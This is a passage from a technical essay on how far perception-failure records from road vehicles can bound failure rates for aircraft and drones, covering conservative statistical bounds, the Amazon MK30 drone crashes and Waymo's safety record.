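At Vero Beach, a parallel runway came into view first and interfered with the system's estimates. According to the main account, the system detected that its estimates were very uncertain and gave no guidance. The appendix, which numbers the flights differently, describes two approaches on which the prototype locked on to something outside the runway and gave erroneous guidance. Balduzzi and colleagues classify a loss of guidance as minor if a pilot is flying. They classify wrong guidance without a warning as major, or as catastrophic if the aircraft is landing itself. A check for unfamiliar images, which they expect to catch such cases, was not yet working on the day.

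The system also briefly mistook a river with two bridges for a runway. It did not engage on the last landing, when the light was well below its stated limits. FAA pilots noted that they could see a runway in the evening that the system had failed to detect.

Eighteen approaches are far too few to estimate a failure rate. Even if all eighteen had succeeded, the 95 per cent upper limit on the chance of failure would be about 15 per cent per approach. The good results in glare are encouraging, but a system that failed on a third of such approaches would still succeed on three in a row about 30 per cent of the time. The tests were more useful for finding failure mechanisms. Road records would have given a reason to test in glare, but not beside a parallel runway or over a river with two bridges.

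Later work has not yet filled the gap. AIN (2025), an aviation news outlet, described further flight tests of Daedalean's technology, but a printed tag similar to a QR code marked the landing site, which made it an easier target than an unmarked field. Engineers working on the highest level of assurance are still using imaginary systems. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) presented safety arguments developed for the FAA around a hypothetical aircraft that uses neural networks to steer along the runway's centre line after touchdown. The aircraft has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, and a low sun at the end of the runway could blind all three.

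## Bounding the failure rate after a change of environment

Flying enough test approaches to measure a landing system's failure rate would take years. Engineers who assess nuclear protection software and driverless cars face the same shortage of data when a system with a long failure-free record moves to a new environment. They have developed methods that use the old record to calculate an upper bound on the new failure rate. These methods give the least favourable result that a few stated assumptions allow, whereas a power prior gives an estimate that depends on a chosen weight.

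### The largest ratio of new to old shares

The simplest ceiling applies when the same system meets the same conditions as before, but in new proportions. Its failure probability under each condition, f_k, stays the same, while that condition's share of demands changes from w_k to w′_k. The new overall failure probability is

p_new = Σ w′_k × f_k = Σ (w′_k / w_k) × (w_k × f_k)

Each term on the right is a condition's contribution to the old failure probability, multiplied by the ratio of its new share to its old one. Let R be the largest of these ratios. Putting R in place of every ratio can only raise the sum, so

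p_new ≤ R × Σ w_k × f_k = R × p_old

For the invented detector that moves from roads to a domain with more low sun, the ratios are 0.67 for clear air, 1.25 for fog and 15 for low sun. The ceiling is therefore 15 × 0.000037, or about 0.00056, compared with a true value of 0.000316. An assessor can calculate the ceiling from the old total and both sets of shares, without knowing the separate miss probabilities.

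The ceiling is too high here because it allows for the possibility that every miss on the road happened in low sun. In the example only 54 per cent did. An assessor who knows how the misses were divided can calculate the exact factor, which is the average of the ratios weighted by each condition's share of the misses:

0.24 × 0.67 + 0.22 × 1.25 + 0.54 × 15 ≈ 8.5

Crash and complaint files often give the weather but not the mileage, so they could supply these weights even when they can't supply a failure rate. The files would have to be a representative sample, though, and drivers may be more likely to report a miss in clear weather than one in fog.

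### Clean records and extra tests

If the old record has no failures, the assessor can only put an upper limit on p_old. Suppose the detector has handled 300,000 road demands without a miss. The 95 per cent limit is then ln(1/0.05) / 300,000, or 0.00001. After the move, it rises to 0.00015.

Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) derived this rule in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* for the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Engineers had tested the protection system of the Sizewell B power station with 5,000 simulated demands, and the IEC 61508 standard assumes that such tests have the same mix of demands as real operation. Bishop and Povyakalo wanted to know what the tests could show about reliability if the mix was different.

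In their analysis, a mismatch divides the number of relevant tests by R. Only 20,000 of the 300,000 road demands affect the new limit: all 6,000 in low sun, 2,000 of the 24,000 in fog, and 12,000 of the 270,000 in clear air.

This also shows which extra tests would help. The limit would return to 0.00001 after another 4.2 million ordinary road demands without a miss, or after another 84,000 demands in low sun and 6,000 in fog, also without a miss.

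The rarest class of demands can have the largest effect on the failure-rate limit. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, a system passes 3,000 tests in five classes, with only six tests in the rarest class. The limit is about 0.001 if real demands match the tests. If the rarest class makes up 10.2 per cent of real demands instead of 0.2 per cent, its share is 51 times its share of the tests, and the limit rises to 0.051. An exact calculation gives 0.040, because the simple formula overestimates when a class has very few tests. Adding 300 tests in that class lowers the limit to about 0.0022, and adding 300 in every class keeps it at 0.001.

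In practice the shares are uncertain too. According to *Guidelines for statistical testing*, errors in the assumed profile can in theory make a reliability estimate wrong by any amount between 0 and 1. Some researchers think realistic errors do little harm, but according to the guidelines there is too little experience to rely on that. For the detector, the road's share of low sun is the first figure to check. If it is 1 per cent instead of 2, R is 30.

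### Unseen conditions and different systems

If a condition never occurred in the old record, its old share is zero and the ratio is infinite. A probability can't exceed 1, so Bishop and Povyakalo's fuller method caps each condition's contribution at its new share. If snow makes up 1 per cent of the new demands and the old record contains none, the limit is at least 0.01, however long the record, because the system might fail every time it snows. For Ariane 5, the unseen condition had a share of 100 per cent, so the limit was 1.

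The ceiling also no longer applies if the system changes, because the derivation uses the same f_k before and after the move. If a retrained detector could fail up to g times as often under some condition, the ceiling becomes g × R × p_old, and g cannot be estimated from the old detector's record. A new camera or a longer distance to the obstacle has the same effect, even if the software stays the same.

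Narrower conditions make constant failure probabilities more believable but tend to raise the ratio R. For example, low sun on the road might be split into sun near the edge of the image, with 1.9 per cent of demands, and sun in the middle, with 0.1 per cent. If the corresponding shares in the target domain are 5 and 25 per cent, R becomes 250, and 300,000 failure-free demands give a limit of 0.0025 instead of 0.00015, because only 300 of them had the sun in the middle. The limit of 0.00015 holds only if both positions of the sun are equally difficult.

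### Measures of representativeness

Safety standards for machine learning ask for test data that represent real use, which requires some way to compare two profiles. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, use two measures. One is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. It runs from 0 for identical profiles to 1 for profiles with nothing in common. For the detector it is

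(0.30 + 0.02 + 0.28) / 2 = 0.30

so no group of conditions differs in its combined share by more than 30 percentage points. The other measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares each profile with the average of the two on a logarithmic scale.

Their method treats the target profile as uncertain. It sorts driving into 32 categories, using two levels each of weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed. The assessor counts how often each category occurs in a sample of real driving and combines the counts with a range of priors instead of a single one. The result is an interval of distances, and a wide interval means the assessor needs more data about the target.

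A small total variation distance does not guarantee a small relative change in the failure rate. If one condition rises from 0.01 per cent of demands to 1 per cent, the distance can be as low as 0.01, but R is 100. The absolute change in failure probability is at most the distance multiplied by the highest f_k. For the detector, this limit is 0.30 × 0.001, or 0.0003, and the actual change is 0.00028. But an assessor who doesn't know the worst condition's miss probability has to assume it could be 1. The limit is then 0.30, which is too high to be useful for rare failures, so R is the safer guide for them.

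Better records would reduce the need for the ceiling. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose estimating a component's failure rate separately for each situation it meets, such as rain at night, and weighting each estimate by how often that situation occurs. When the situation is uncertain, the method splits each observation between the possibilities, so one with a 70 per cent chance of having come from rain counts as 0.7 of an observation in rain and 0.3 in dry weather. Herd and colleagues tried this on a detector trained on road images and found that a single pooled failure rate hid gaps in the data and weaknesses in particular situations. Given a carmaker's estimates in this form, a designer in another field could substitute how often each situation occurs there and recalculate the overall rate, provided that the situations really were the same.

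### Conservative Bayesian inference

The ratio ceiling does not use anything an assessor knows about the quality of the system. Design reviews, simulations and experience with similar products usually justify some belief about that quality, but rarely a complete prior. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a few such beliefs and gives the least favourable posterior across all priors consistent with them.

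Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to driverless cars. The assessor states a probability θ that the car's failure rate is at or below an engineering goal ε. The question is how confident the assessor should be, after n miles without a failure, that the rate is at most p, a less demanding requirement. Infinitely many priors fit the stated belief, but the worst is simple. It places all of θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. Among cars that meet the goal, one exactly at ε is the least likely to have a clean record. Among unacceptable cars, one just above p is the most likely to have one. The lowest possible confidence is therefore

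θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

In the study, the goal is a death rate one hundredth of that of human drivers. If the assessor starts out 90 per cent confident that the car meets this goal, 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95 per cent confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver. If the assessor starts out only 10 per cent confident, 476 million miles are needed. Kalra and Paddock's classical calculation required 275 million.

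Most of the saving comes from a strong belief that somebody has to justify, for example by verifying a simple backup system that can stop the car. Driving without failures also can't justify confidence in any failure rate below ε, because that belief allows every car that meets the goal to have a failure rate of exactly ε.

#### When the record contains failures

Perception records usually contain failures, and these change the worst case. Zhao and colleagues add a floor, the lowest failure rate that any car could achieve. They set it at one death in 10^15 miles, since a tyre can burst even if the software is perfect. After a death, the worst prior typically puts good cars at the floor instead of the goal. Good cars would then be almost perfect, so the death is strong evidence that this car isn't one of them. The rest of the prior moves to the unacceptable rate that best explains the record.

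With one death and 90 per cent initial confidence, the car needs 3.9 billion miles to support a claim of at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles. That is more than three times the 1.15 billion required by a standard Bayesian calculation with a flat prior. But the conservative result depends heavily on the floor. If the floor were one death in 10^12 miles, the requirement would fall to about 2.2 billion. An assessor with failures on record therefore has to defend the floor as carefully as the goal, even though nobody will ever measure a failure rate that low.

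### The belief that the new environment is no worse

Zhao and colleagues also consider a car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death and then moves to another. The assessor believes, with probability φ, that its death rate is no higher there than in the first city. If φ is 1, the car needs no more miles. If φ is 0.99, it needs about 19 million more. If φ is 0.8, it needs about 170 million more, which is more than twice what it needed in the first city. The comparison with the first city is a little unfair, because the assessor started out 90 per cent confident that the car met the goal there and had no such direct belief about the second.

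Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, give the assessor direct beliefs about both environments. Their car drives in the same city in winter and then in summer. It meets a series of traffic scenarios, here called runs, and fails each with probability X_A in winter and X_B in summer. The assessor's beliefs are:

- X_A is at most 0.0001, with probability 0.8.
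- X_B is at most 0.0001, with probability 0.8.
- X_B is no higher than X_A, with probability 0.9.

The belief that summer is no worse than winter is based on summer's smaller share of adverse scenarios, 9 per cent compared with 14 per cent in winter. The assessor wants confidence that X_B is at most 0.001. With 200 clean summer runs, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report a worst-case confidence of 0.844 with no winter runs and 0.899 with 1,000 clean winter runs. They conclude that 1,000 runs in the old environment can replace about 120 in the new one.

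#### A check of the example

Both confidence figures are too high. The following prior satisfies all three beliefs:

| Probability | Winter failure probability | Summer failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | just above 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 1 | just above 0.001 |

With no winter runs, only the summer column matters. It has a probability of 0.8 at 0.0001 and 0.2 just above 0.001, so after 200 clean summer runs the confidence is

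0.8 × 0.9999^200 / (0.8 × 0.9999^200 + 0.2 × 0.999^200) ≈ 0.827

A worst case cannot be higher than the result of a prior that the beliefs allow, so 0.844 must be wrong. The paper omits its proof and refers to earlier work. That work includes Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement & Statistical Evidence*, which gives a worst-case formula for the same set of beliefs. For a clean winter runs (at least one) and b clean summer runs, it becomes

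0.7 × 0.9999^(a + b) / [0.7 × 0.9999^(a + b) + 0.1 × 0.999^b + 0.1 × 0.999^(a + b)]

With 200 clean summer runs, the results are:

| Clean winter runs | Worst-case confidence | Summer runs they replace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.827 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.807 | −148 |
| 500 | 0.832 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 0.847 | 163 |
| 2,200 | 0.858 | 261 |
| 10,000 | 0.755 | −489 |

The correct figure for 1,000 winter runs is therefore 0.847, not 0.899, and those runs replace about 163 summer runs, not 120. The conclusion that old runs can replace a modest number of new ones still holds.

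Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe a benefit that rises and then levels off, but the worst-case confidence peaks at about 2,200 winter runs and then falls. After 10,000 failure-free winter runs, it is lower than with no winter runs.

Zhao and colleagues found the same effect in their two cities and called it "too good to be true". A very long clean record suggests that the car is almost perfect in winter. The assessor has allowed a 10 per cent chance that summer is worse, and the stated beliefs are consistent with all of that chance applying to cars that are almost perfect in winter and unacceptable in summer. The drop after a single run has a different cause, which is that some priors pair good summer performance with certain failure in winter, and one clean winter run rules out that combination.

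The belief that summer is no worse must also be strong to be useful. By the same formula, with the other beliefs unchanged, clean winter runs, however many there are, improve on the summer runs alone only if φ is above about 0.87.

The ratio ceiling gives a much less conservative result for the same seasons. If the car's failure probability in adverse scenarios is the same in both seasons, and so is its failure probability in all other scenarios, the largest ratio is 91/86, or 1.06. A thousand winter runs then count as about 945 summer runs. Almost all of the difference between 945 and 163 comes from allowing a 10 per cent doubt and assuming it has the worst possible effect.

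#### A belief that holds however safe the old environment was

The fall in confidence disappears if the assessor can defend a stronger belief, which Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, call unconditional improvement. This is the belief that, whatever the old failure probability was, there is a probability φ that the new one is no higher. Adding an independent safety monitor to a car could justify this belief, because the car should then fail only in cases where it would have failed before. In their calculations, more failure-free runs in the old situation always raise confidence in the new one.

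The old record still has a limited value. As it grows without end, the worst-case confidence approaches

φ(1 − ε)^b / [φ(1 − ε)^b + (1 − φ)(1 − p)^b]

where b is again the number of clean runs in the new situation. With the figures from the seasonal example, this is 0.90 before any summer runs and 0.915 after 200. Reaching 0.95 takes about 830 clean summer runs, compared with about 1,730 if the assessor has no winter record at all. An endless record from the old environment therefore saves only about half of the new testing. The doubt about whether the environments compare as claimed remains, and only runs in the new one can reduce it.

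### Missing detail and repeated conditions

A failure count can mislead even an assessor who uses it conservatively. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study records that don't distinguish false alarms from misses. Their example is a monitor that either allows a driverless car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The missing detail makes no difference if the record contains no failures, but it can matter a great deal after a single failure.

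If the assessor sets a floor for the monitor's total failure probability but not for each kind of failure, a good monitor could have misses but no false alarms. In the worst case, one false alarm then proves that the monitor isn't good, and no amount of failure-free operation can restore confidence. A less detailed record gives a more favourable result, because an assessor who knows only that "a failure" occurred can't rule out that the monitor is good and regains confidence after a finite number of failure-free decisions.

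The permanent loss of confidence is an extreme outcome that results from allowing a false alarm rate of zero. If each kind of failure has the same minimum rate above zero, knowing which kind occurred typically only halves the odds in the monitor's favour. The warning still applies directly to road data, where a single total might mix phantom braking with missed vehicles.

Distinguishing unnecessary braking from braking that prevented a crash also takes work, because no crash follows in either case. Salako and Muhammad suggest simulating what would have happened if the car had not braked, but accept that such simulations are not always conclusive.

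All the formulas above also treat demands as independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lets the assessor include doubt about this assumption. In the extreme case, every failure is followed by another, and a system that fails on 0.1 per cent of demands has a 99.9 per cent chance of a clean record, however long the test. With 80 per cent initial confidence and the rates from the seasonal example, 2,000 clean runs give a worst-case confidence of 0.96 under independence. If a quarter of the remaining 20 per cent is assigned to a system whose failures all come together, the result falls to 0.90. An assessor has good reason for this doubt when a fleet drives the same few roads in the same weather every day.

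### Is air ever "no worse than" road?

Salako and colleagues describe a case in which "no worse than" follows from arithmetic. Engineers test a system in a deliberately stressful environment and then use it in a milder one. The argument has two conditions:

1. Within each type of demand, the test resembles real use, so the failure probability is the same.
2. The types of demand most likely to cause failure are more common in the test than in real use.

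Roads don't satisfy the condition on frequency if low sun is more common in the target domain. The invented detector fails about 8.5 times as often after its move. An operator could avoid this by banning approaches in low sun, which would rule out 30 per cent of approaches. Clear air would then make up 86 per cent of the remaining demands and fog 14 per cent, and the failure probability would be 0.000023, lower than the road's 0.000037.

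Weather limits can't satisfy the condition on resemblance, because oncoming aircraft would still look smaller than stopped cars and appear against different backgrounds. An engineer could instead select evidence from a carmaker's logs, which might contain many cases in which the detector had to find an object as small and faint as a distant aircraft. If those cases were at least as difficult as the ones in flight, and the detector stayed the same, they could serve as the stressful test. This selection would exclude most of the fleet's demands, and someone would have to show that a small, faint car on a road is as difficult to detect as an aircraft in the sky.

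The argument is most plausible for slow tasks at short range, such as reading signs from a taxiing aircraft. Even there, the assessor needs a value for φ. Salako and colleagues recommend basing it on how often similar claims have proved wrong, but there is almost no such history for perception systems moved from cars to aircraft. The Ariane 5 failure is a reason for caution, because its sensor unit had been through tough environmental tests and engineers might well have given the "no worse than" claim a probability above 0.9.

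"No more than 15 times worse" is easier to defend than "no worse". An assessor could support it with sun angles, runway directions and flight times, which critics could check. Doubt about the factor would still limit confidence, just as doubt about "no worse" does. If the factor is certain and the failure probabilities under each condition stay the same, 300,000 road encounters without a failure give a limit of 0.00015 per encounter. That would just satisfy the airport sign detector's objective of 0.0002 per sign, but a factor above 20 would make the limit too high.

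## Amazon's delivery drones and false lidar readings in rain

Engineers can seldom check whether knowledge of perception failures in cars would have helped an aircraft designer, because investigators have publicly explained few accidents involving aircraft that depend on machine perception. Accidents involving two of Amazon's delivery drones are an exception. According to press reports, rain caused false lidar readings, an effect that car engineers had studied for more than a decade. The official findings give less support to this explanation, so the accidents are weaker evidence for the value of road experience than the press reports suggest.

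### Two crashes in four minutes

Amazon's MK30 delivery drone has six propellers, takes off vertically, cruises like an aeroplane and drops its package from about 13 feet. The FAA gives its weight as about 78 pounds. On 16 December 2024, Amazon was testing a software upgrade at its range in Pendleton, Oregon. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, describes two crashes that day. One drone dropped its package at a dummy house, flew back to an asphalt pad and began to land. At 217 feet it cut power to all its propellers and fell. Four minutes later, a second drone did the same at 183 feet. Nobody was hurt. Ignoring air resistance, a fall from 217 feet takes 3.7 seconds and ends at about 80 mph.

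The NTSB's record for one of the drones, as reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of engine power. That statement does not mention lidar or rain. Bloomberg, whose reporters had read other NTSB documents, reported that faulty lidar readings made the software register a landing, and that the update had made the lidar more prone to false readings in rain.

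Bloomberg says the drones were flying in light rain, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, an article about a later incident, says the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area on the day of those flights. The NTSB record lists visual meteorological conditions, meaning pilots could have flown by sight, but light rain can fall in such conditions, and a weather station can miss a brief shower. It is therefore unclear whether rain played a role, though the update's role is well established.

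Lidar probably played a part. An Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company now used several sensor inputs so that an errant lidar reading could not cause an accident, and it would have had little reason to make that change if lidar had worked properly.

Bloomberg wrote only that the update had made the sensors more susceptible to rain. DroneDJ (2025) and Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes* later wrote that it had increased the sensors' sensitivity, which made the mechanism sound more certain. A lidar set to accept weaker echoes would pick up more raindrops, but a badly chosen filter could have the same effect. An engineer who relied on the later accounts might test the wrong setting.

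### How rain produces a false echo

A lidar sends out a pulse of light and times the echo:

distance = speed of light × echo time / 2

At a height of 217 feet (66 metres), a lidar pulse takes 0.44 microseconds to reach the ground and return. A raindrop one metre below the sensor reflects a little of the light back after 0.007 microseconds. If the software accepts that first echo, it records a height of one metre.

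The drop intercepts very little of the beam, but it is much closer than the ground. In a simple model, the strength of an echo is proportional to the share of the beam that the object intercepts, divided by the square of its distance. Suppose that the drop intercepts a thousandth of the beam and reflects light as well as the ground does:

drop: 0.001 / 1² = 0.001

ground: 1 / 66² ≈ 0.00023

The drop's echo is then about four times as strong. Most light passes through a real raindrop, so the ratio is usually lower. But rain also weakens the echo from the ground, and water on the sensor's cover can scatter light straight back into the sensor.

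Car engineers knew this well before 2024. In *Influences of weather phenomena on automotive laser radar systems*, Rasshofer, Spies and Spies (2011) described how weather physically disturbs a car's lidar and built their models of these effects into a simulator for testing real sensors on a bench. In *Weather Influence and Classification with Automotive Lidar Sensors*, Heinzler, Schindler and colleagues (2019) recorded data from car lidars in heavy rain and dense fog and showed that software could recognise either condition from that data alone, at least in a controlled environment.

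Dust can also produce false echoes, and the drone evidence for dust is firmer. While its drones were out of service in early 2025, Amazon said that dust at its Phoenix-area site could interfere with sensor readings and, in "extremely rare cases", cause inaccurate altitude data. According to FLYING, Amazon discovered the problem after it began flying in the desert, and gave it as the reason for pausing deliveries from January to April. Amazon told Bloomberg that the December crashes were not the primary reason for the pause. The FAA approved changes to the drones' altitude sensing on 12 March.

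### What a road record could have supplied

A drone designer who read the car research in 2024 could have learned that airborne particles can make a lidar detect a solid object where there is none. The designer could also have learned to test the lidar with water or dust between it and the ground.

Engineers could run such a test without a flight by mounting the drone's sensors on a 30-metre mast, spraying water beneath them and counting how often the software registers a landing. They would have to repeat the test after every update that affects altitude readings. Amazon already stages difficult conditions, including fog and obstructed landing zones, according to FLYING. In a February 2025 test described in the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), staff deliberately put a cart in the delivery area.

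If there was no rain at Pendleton, a spray test might still have exposed the fault, but only if rain and the real trigger affected the software in the same way. In that case, replaying recorded landings through the new software would have been the better test, and an engineer could think of that without any record of perception failures on the road.

Wet ground can cause opposite lidar errors in cars and drones. A car's lidar points along the road at a shallow angle, so a smooth film of water reflects much of the pulse forwards and the road surface may be missing from the data. A drone's altitude sensor points straight down, so the same film can reflect the pulse directly back and produce an unusually strong echo. A drone designer who assumed from experience with cars that wet ground gives no echo would prepare for the wrong error.

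### Why it could not have supplied a frequency

In *Predicting the Influence of Rain on LIDAR in ADAS* (advanced driver assistance systems), Goodin, Carruth and colleagues (2019) wrote that the influence of rain was well known but lacked quantitative analysis. A car's lidar typically collects thousands of points in each sweep, and its software can discard an isolated point that disappears in the next sweep. Better figures for the share of pulses that hit raindrops therefore wouldn't show how often a car brakes for rain, let alone how often a drone registers a landing while still in the air.

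Even the MK30's own earlier flights could not have provided the failure rate, because Amazon updated the software after them. The crashes suggest that the new software failed often in that morning's conditions. If each landing had a 1 per cent chance of failure, two landings in a row would both fail once in 10,000 times. The crashes would be weaker evidence if Amazon made many other landings that morning, but that number isn't public. They also count as little more than one observation of how often such conditions arise, because both happened on the same morning with the same software.

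Amazon will need a very low rate of false landings. FLYING reports that the company aims to make 500 million drone deliveries a year by 2030. If one delivery in ten million led to a false landing, 50 drones a year would fall from the air.

### The same error with different consequences

On a road, a false object ahead usually makes the car brake. That can cause a rear-end collision, but the car remains under control, and the driver can press the accelerator. At Pendleton, the software apparently took a false surface below the drone as the end of the flight. The consequence depended on which command the reading could trigger:

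| Vehicle and situation | Likely response to a false nearby object | Can it recover? |
|---|---|---|
| Car on a motorway | Brakes | Usually, once the object disappears from the data |
| Driverless car waiting to move off | Stays where it is | Yes, though it may block traffic |
| Drone cruising on its measured height | Climbs | Usually, if the airspace above is clear |
| Drone landing | Stops its motors | Not without height and time to restart them |

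The last row comes from the drone's design, so road data can't fill it in. An engineer can find it by listing the commands that the drone can't undo and asking which false readings could trigger each one. Stopping the motors belongs on that list whatever the cause. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) investigated a Phoenix Wings Orca drone that lost motor power and fell from 60 metres with its parachute disabled. The cause was a software bug, not a perception failure. When the drone came within range of a second pilot's controller, which was still set to the disarm position, the bug let that controller cut the power.

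Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had more protection against wrongly detecting a landing. It had two "squat switches", metal prongs under the body that the ground pushes in on touchdown, according to three people familiar with the programme who spoke to Bloomberg. One of them said the software confirmed a landing only if two of the three sensors, the lidar and the two switches, agreed. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30. One source suggested this was because the MK27 was meant to land in customers' gardens, whereas the MK30 drops its packages from the air.

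Some invented figures show how much such a vote can help. Suppose each switch is wrongly pressed in one landing in 10,000, independently of the other. Even if rain makes the lidar wrong every time, the drone registers a false landing only when at least one switch is also wrong, or about once in 5,000 landings. Without the switches, it would register one every time. The switches help this much because rain doesn't press them. A second lidar would help much less, since the same rain could cause false readings in both.

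Amazon called Bloomberg's reporting misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that the old system would have prevented the accident. It also said that it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and that the MK30 was safer than earlier models. The objection has some merit, because the NTSB blamed an altitude indication from a software update, and switches protect against bad software only if the system that stops the motors still uses them. But a check that uses different physics from the lidar is a sensible safeguard, and it needn't be a switch. For example, software can reject a drop in measured height from 66 metres to zero in a tenth of a second, because the drone would have to be falling at an impossible 660 metres per second.

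### Collisions with a crane and cables

Later MK30 accidents add little to the evidence on perception so far. On 1 October 2025, two of the drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the agency's records, describes the first collision. Amazon's ground crew scanned the area from rooftops at about 6:58 a.m. and saw no obstruction. The operator raised the crane between 7:30 and 8:00. Its boom reached about 197 feet, and the drone's planned route was at about 200 feet. The weather was clear, with ten miles of visibility. According to the site's entry on the second drone, it set off on its route more than seven minutes after the first had stopped recording data.

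These factual records give no probable cause. According to DroneDJ, Amazon insisted that the drones had worked as intended and added inspections for moving structures such as cranes. If Amazon is right, the problem was a survey that went out of date within about an hour. FLYING says the MK30 is designed to make an emergency landing when it encounters an unexpected obstacle, so it is also possible that the drones failed to detect the crane. Until investigators determine the cause, an assessor shouldn't count the crane collisions as perception failures.

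An MK30 clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, in November 2025, and a year later a drone hit power lines and a garage near Detroit (Betz, 2026, *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable*). If investigators trace either collision to a perception failure, road records would also have given little warning of it, because cars rarely have to detect a thin wire overhead.

### Guarding against hindsight

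After an accident, it is easy to find the one road report that resembles it and forget the rest. A fairer test starts with the warnings that a designer could have drawn from the roads before December 2024, and counts how many came true. The list below uses mechanisms from car research and road incidents known by then:

| Mechanism on the road | Relevant to a delivery drone? | Publicly reported in the MK30? |
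|---|---|---|
| Sun glare blinds a camera | Yes | No |
| Fog hides objects from a camera | Yes | No |
| Dust impairs a sensor | Yes | Yes, by Amazon |
| Rain returns lidar pulses | Yes | Disputed |
| Shadows look like obstacles | Yes | No |
| Radar echoes from bridges look like obstacles | Only if it uses radar | No |
| Snow covers lane markings | Hardly | No |
| A branch hides part of a sign | For other partly hidden objects | No |
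| Stored dimensions override a correct measurement | Yes | No |

One of the nine warnings came true, and perhaps a second did, but this score depends on how the warnings are grouped. Splitting glare into low sun, reflections and headlights would add two warnings that didn't come true, while merging rain and dust into "particles in the air" would turn one confirmed case and one disputed case into a single success. "Not reported" is also weak evidence that a warning was wrong, because Amazon publishes little about its flights and may have designed its drones to avoid some of these problems.

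The score also doesn't show that the road record was a better guide than an ordinary list of aviation hazards. An aircraft engineer might well have tested an optical altitude sensor in rain and dust without consulting that record. To show that the road record adds something, an assessor would need cases in which it pointed to a drone failure that other sources had missed, and the MK30 provides no clear one.

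Testing can be worthwhile even when the score is low. If the nine tests cost $50,000 each ($450,000 in total) and together have a 10 per cent chance of preventing a $10 million loss, the expected saving is $1 million, so they are worth doing even if most find nothing. But an engineer shouldn't assume that the most alarming failure mechanism on the road is the most likely one in the air.

A warning should also be specific enough to test. A designer can test the claim that "rain close to the sensor may make the drone register a landing above 50 metres and stop its motors", and it could prove false. "Bad weather may affect sensors" will almost always come true somewhere and gives a designer almost nothing to test. Experience with road vehicles could have supplied the first half of the more specific warning, but the second half required knowing how the MK30 determined that it had landed.

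## Waymo's record when its cars enter new conditions

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, faces an easier kind of transfer than a drone designer who studies road failures. The designer has to allow for a different vehicle, task and set of consequences. Waymo's cars stay on US roads and keep much the same sensors and software, while the cities, weather and types of road change. Waymo also publishes the distance its cars have driven, which most failure records lack. By the end of June 2026, they had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver in five metropolitan areas.

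### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Waymo calculates that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes over that distance than human drivers would have had, or about 183 instead of 1,024. The rate was 0.67 per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77.

Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports companies must file with NHTSA. It bases the human crash rate on police records and traffic estimates for the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. The second rate is the fair comparison for a robotaxi that crashes after 100 miles.

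Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the injury crashes that police never hear of, which NHTSA estimates at about 32 per cent of the total. This adjustment is easier to dispute. Without it, the reduction would be about 74 per cent. Crashes in which an airbag opened were 82 per cent less frequent than the benchmark, without any such correction.

Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust the benchmark for the time of day because the traffic data are annual averages. The benchmark also includes drunk drivers, so the 82 per cent doesn't show how the cars compare with a sober, attentive person. Quartz (2026) reported analysts' concerns that the cars travel only on pre-mapped urban roads and that catastrophic crashes are rare. Waymo's 95 per cent reduction in crashes with a serious injury or death is based on three crashes, where the benchmark predicts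 58. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent, which is still large. Deaths alone are rarer, and by Kalra and Paddock's calculation, 271 million miles would fall just short of showing that the cars matched the human death rate, even if nobody had died.

A bigger limitation for transferring the record is that it measures crashes. A robotaxi that illegally passes a school bus and hits nobody adds miles but no crash, so it slightly improves the rate. The reduction in injury crashes was 82 per cent when Waymo had driven 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) gave the same figure at 220 million. The figure was unchanged through June, although by then the company had decided on recalls over flooded roads and freeway construction.

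### Stopped school buses

In September 2025, Waymo's cars began stopping for school buses with flashing red lights and then driving on before the lights went off. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it wrote and NHTSA published. The cars had a feature that kept them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that the car was obstructing the bus it was waiting for, or another priority vehicle, and moved the car on.

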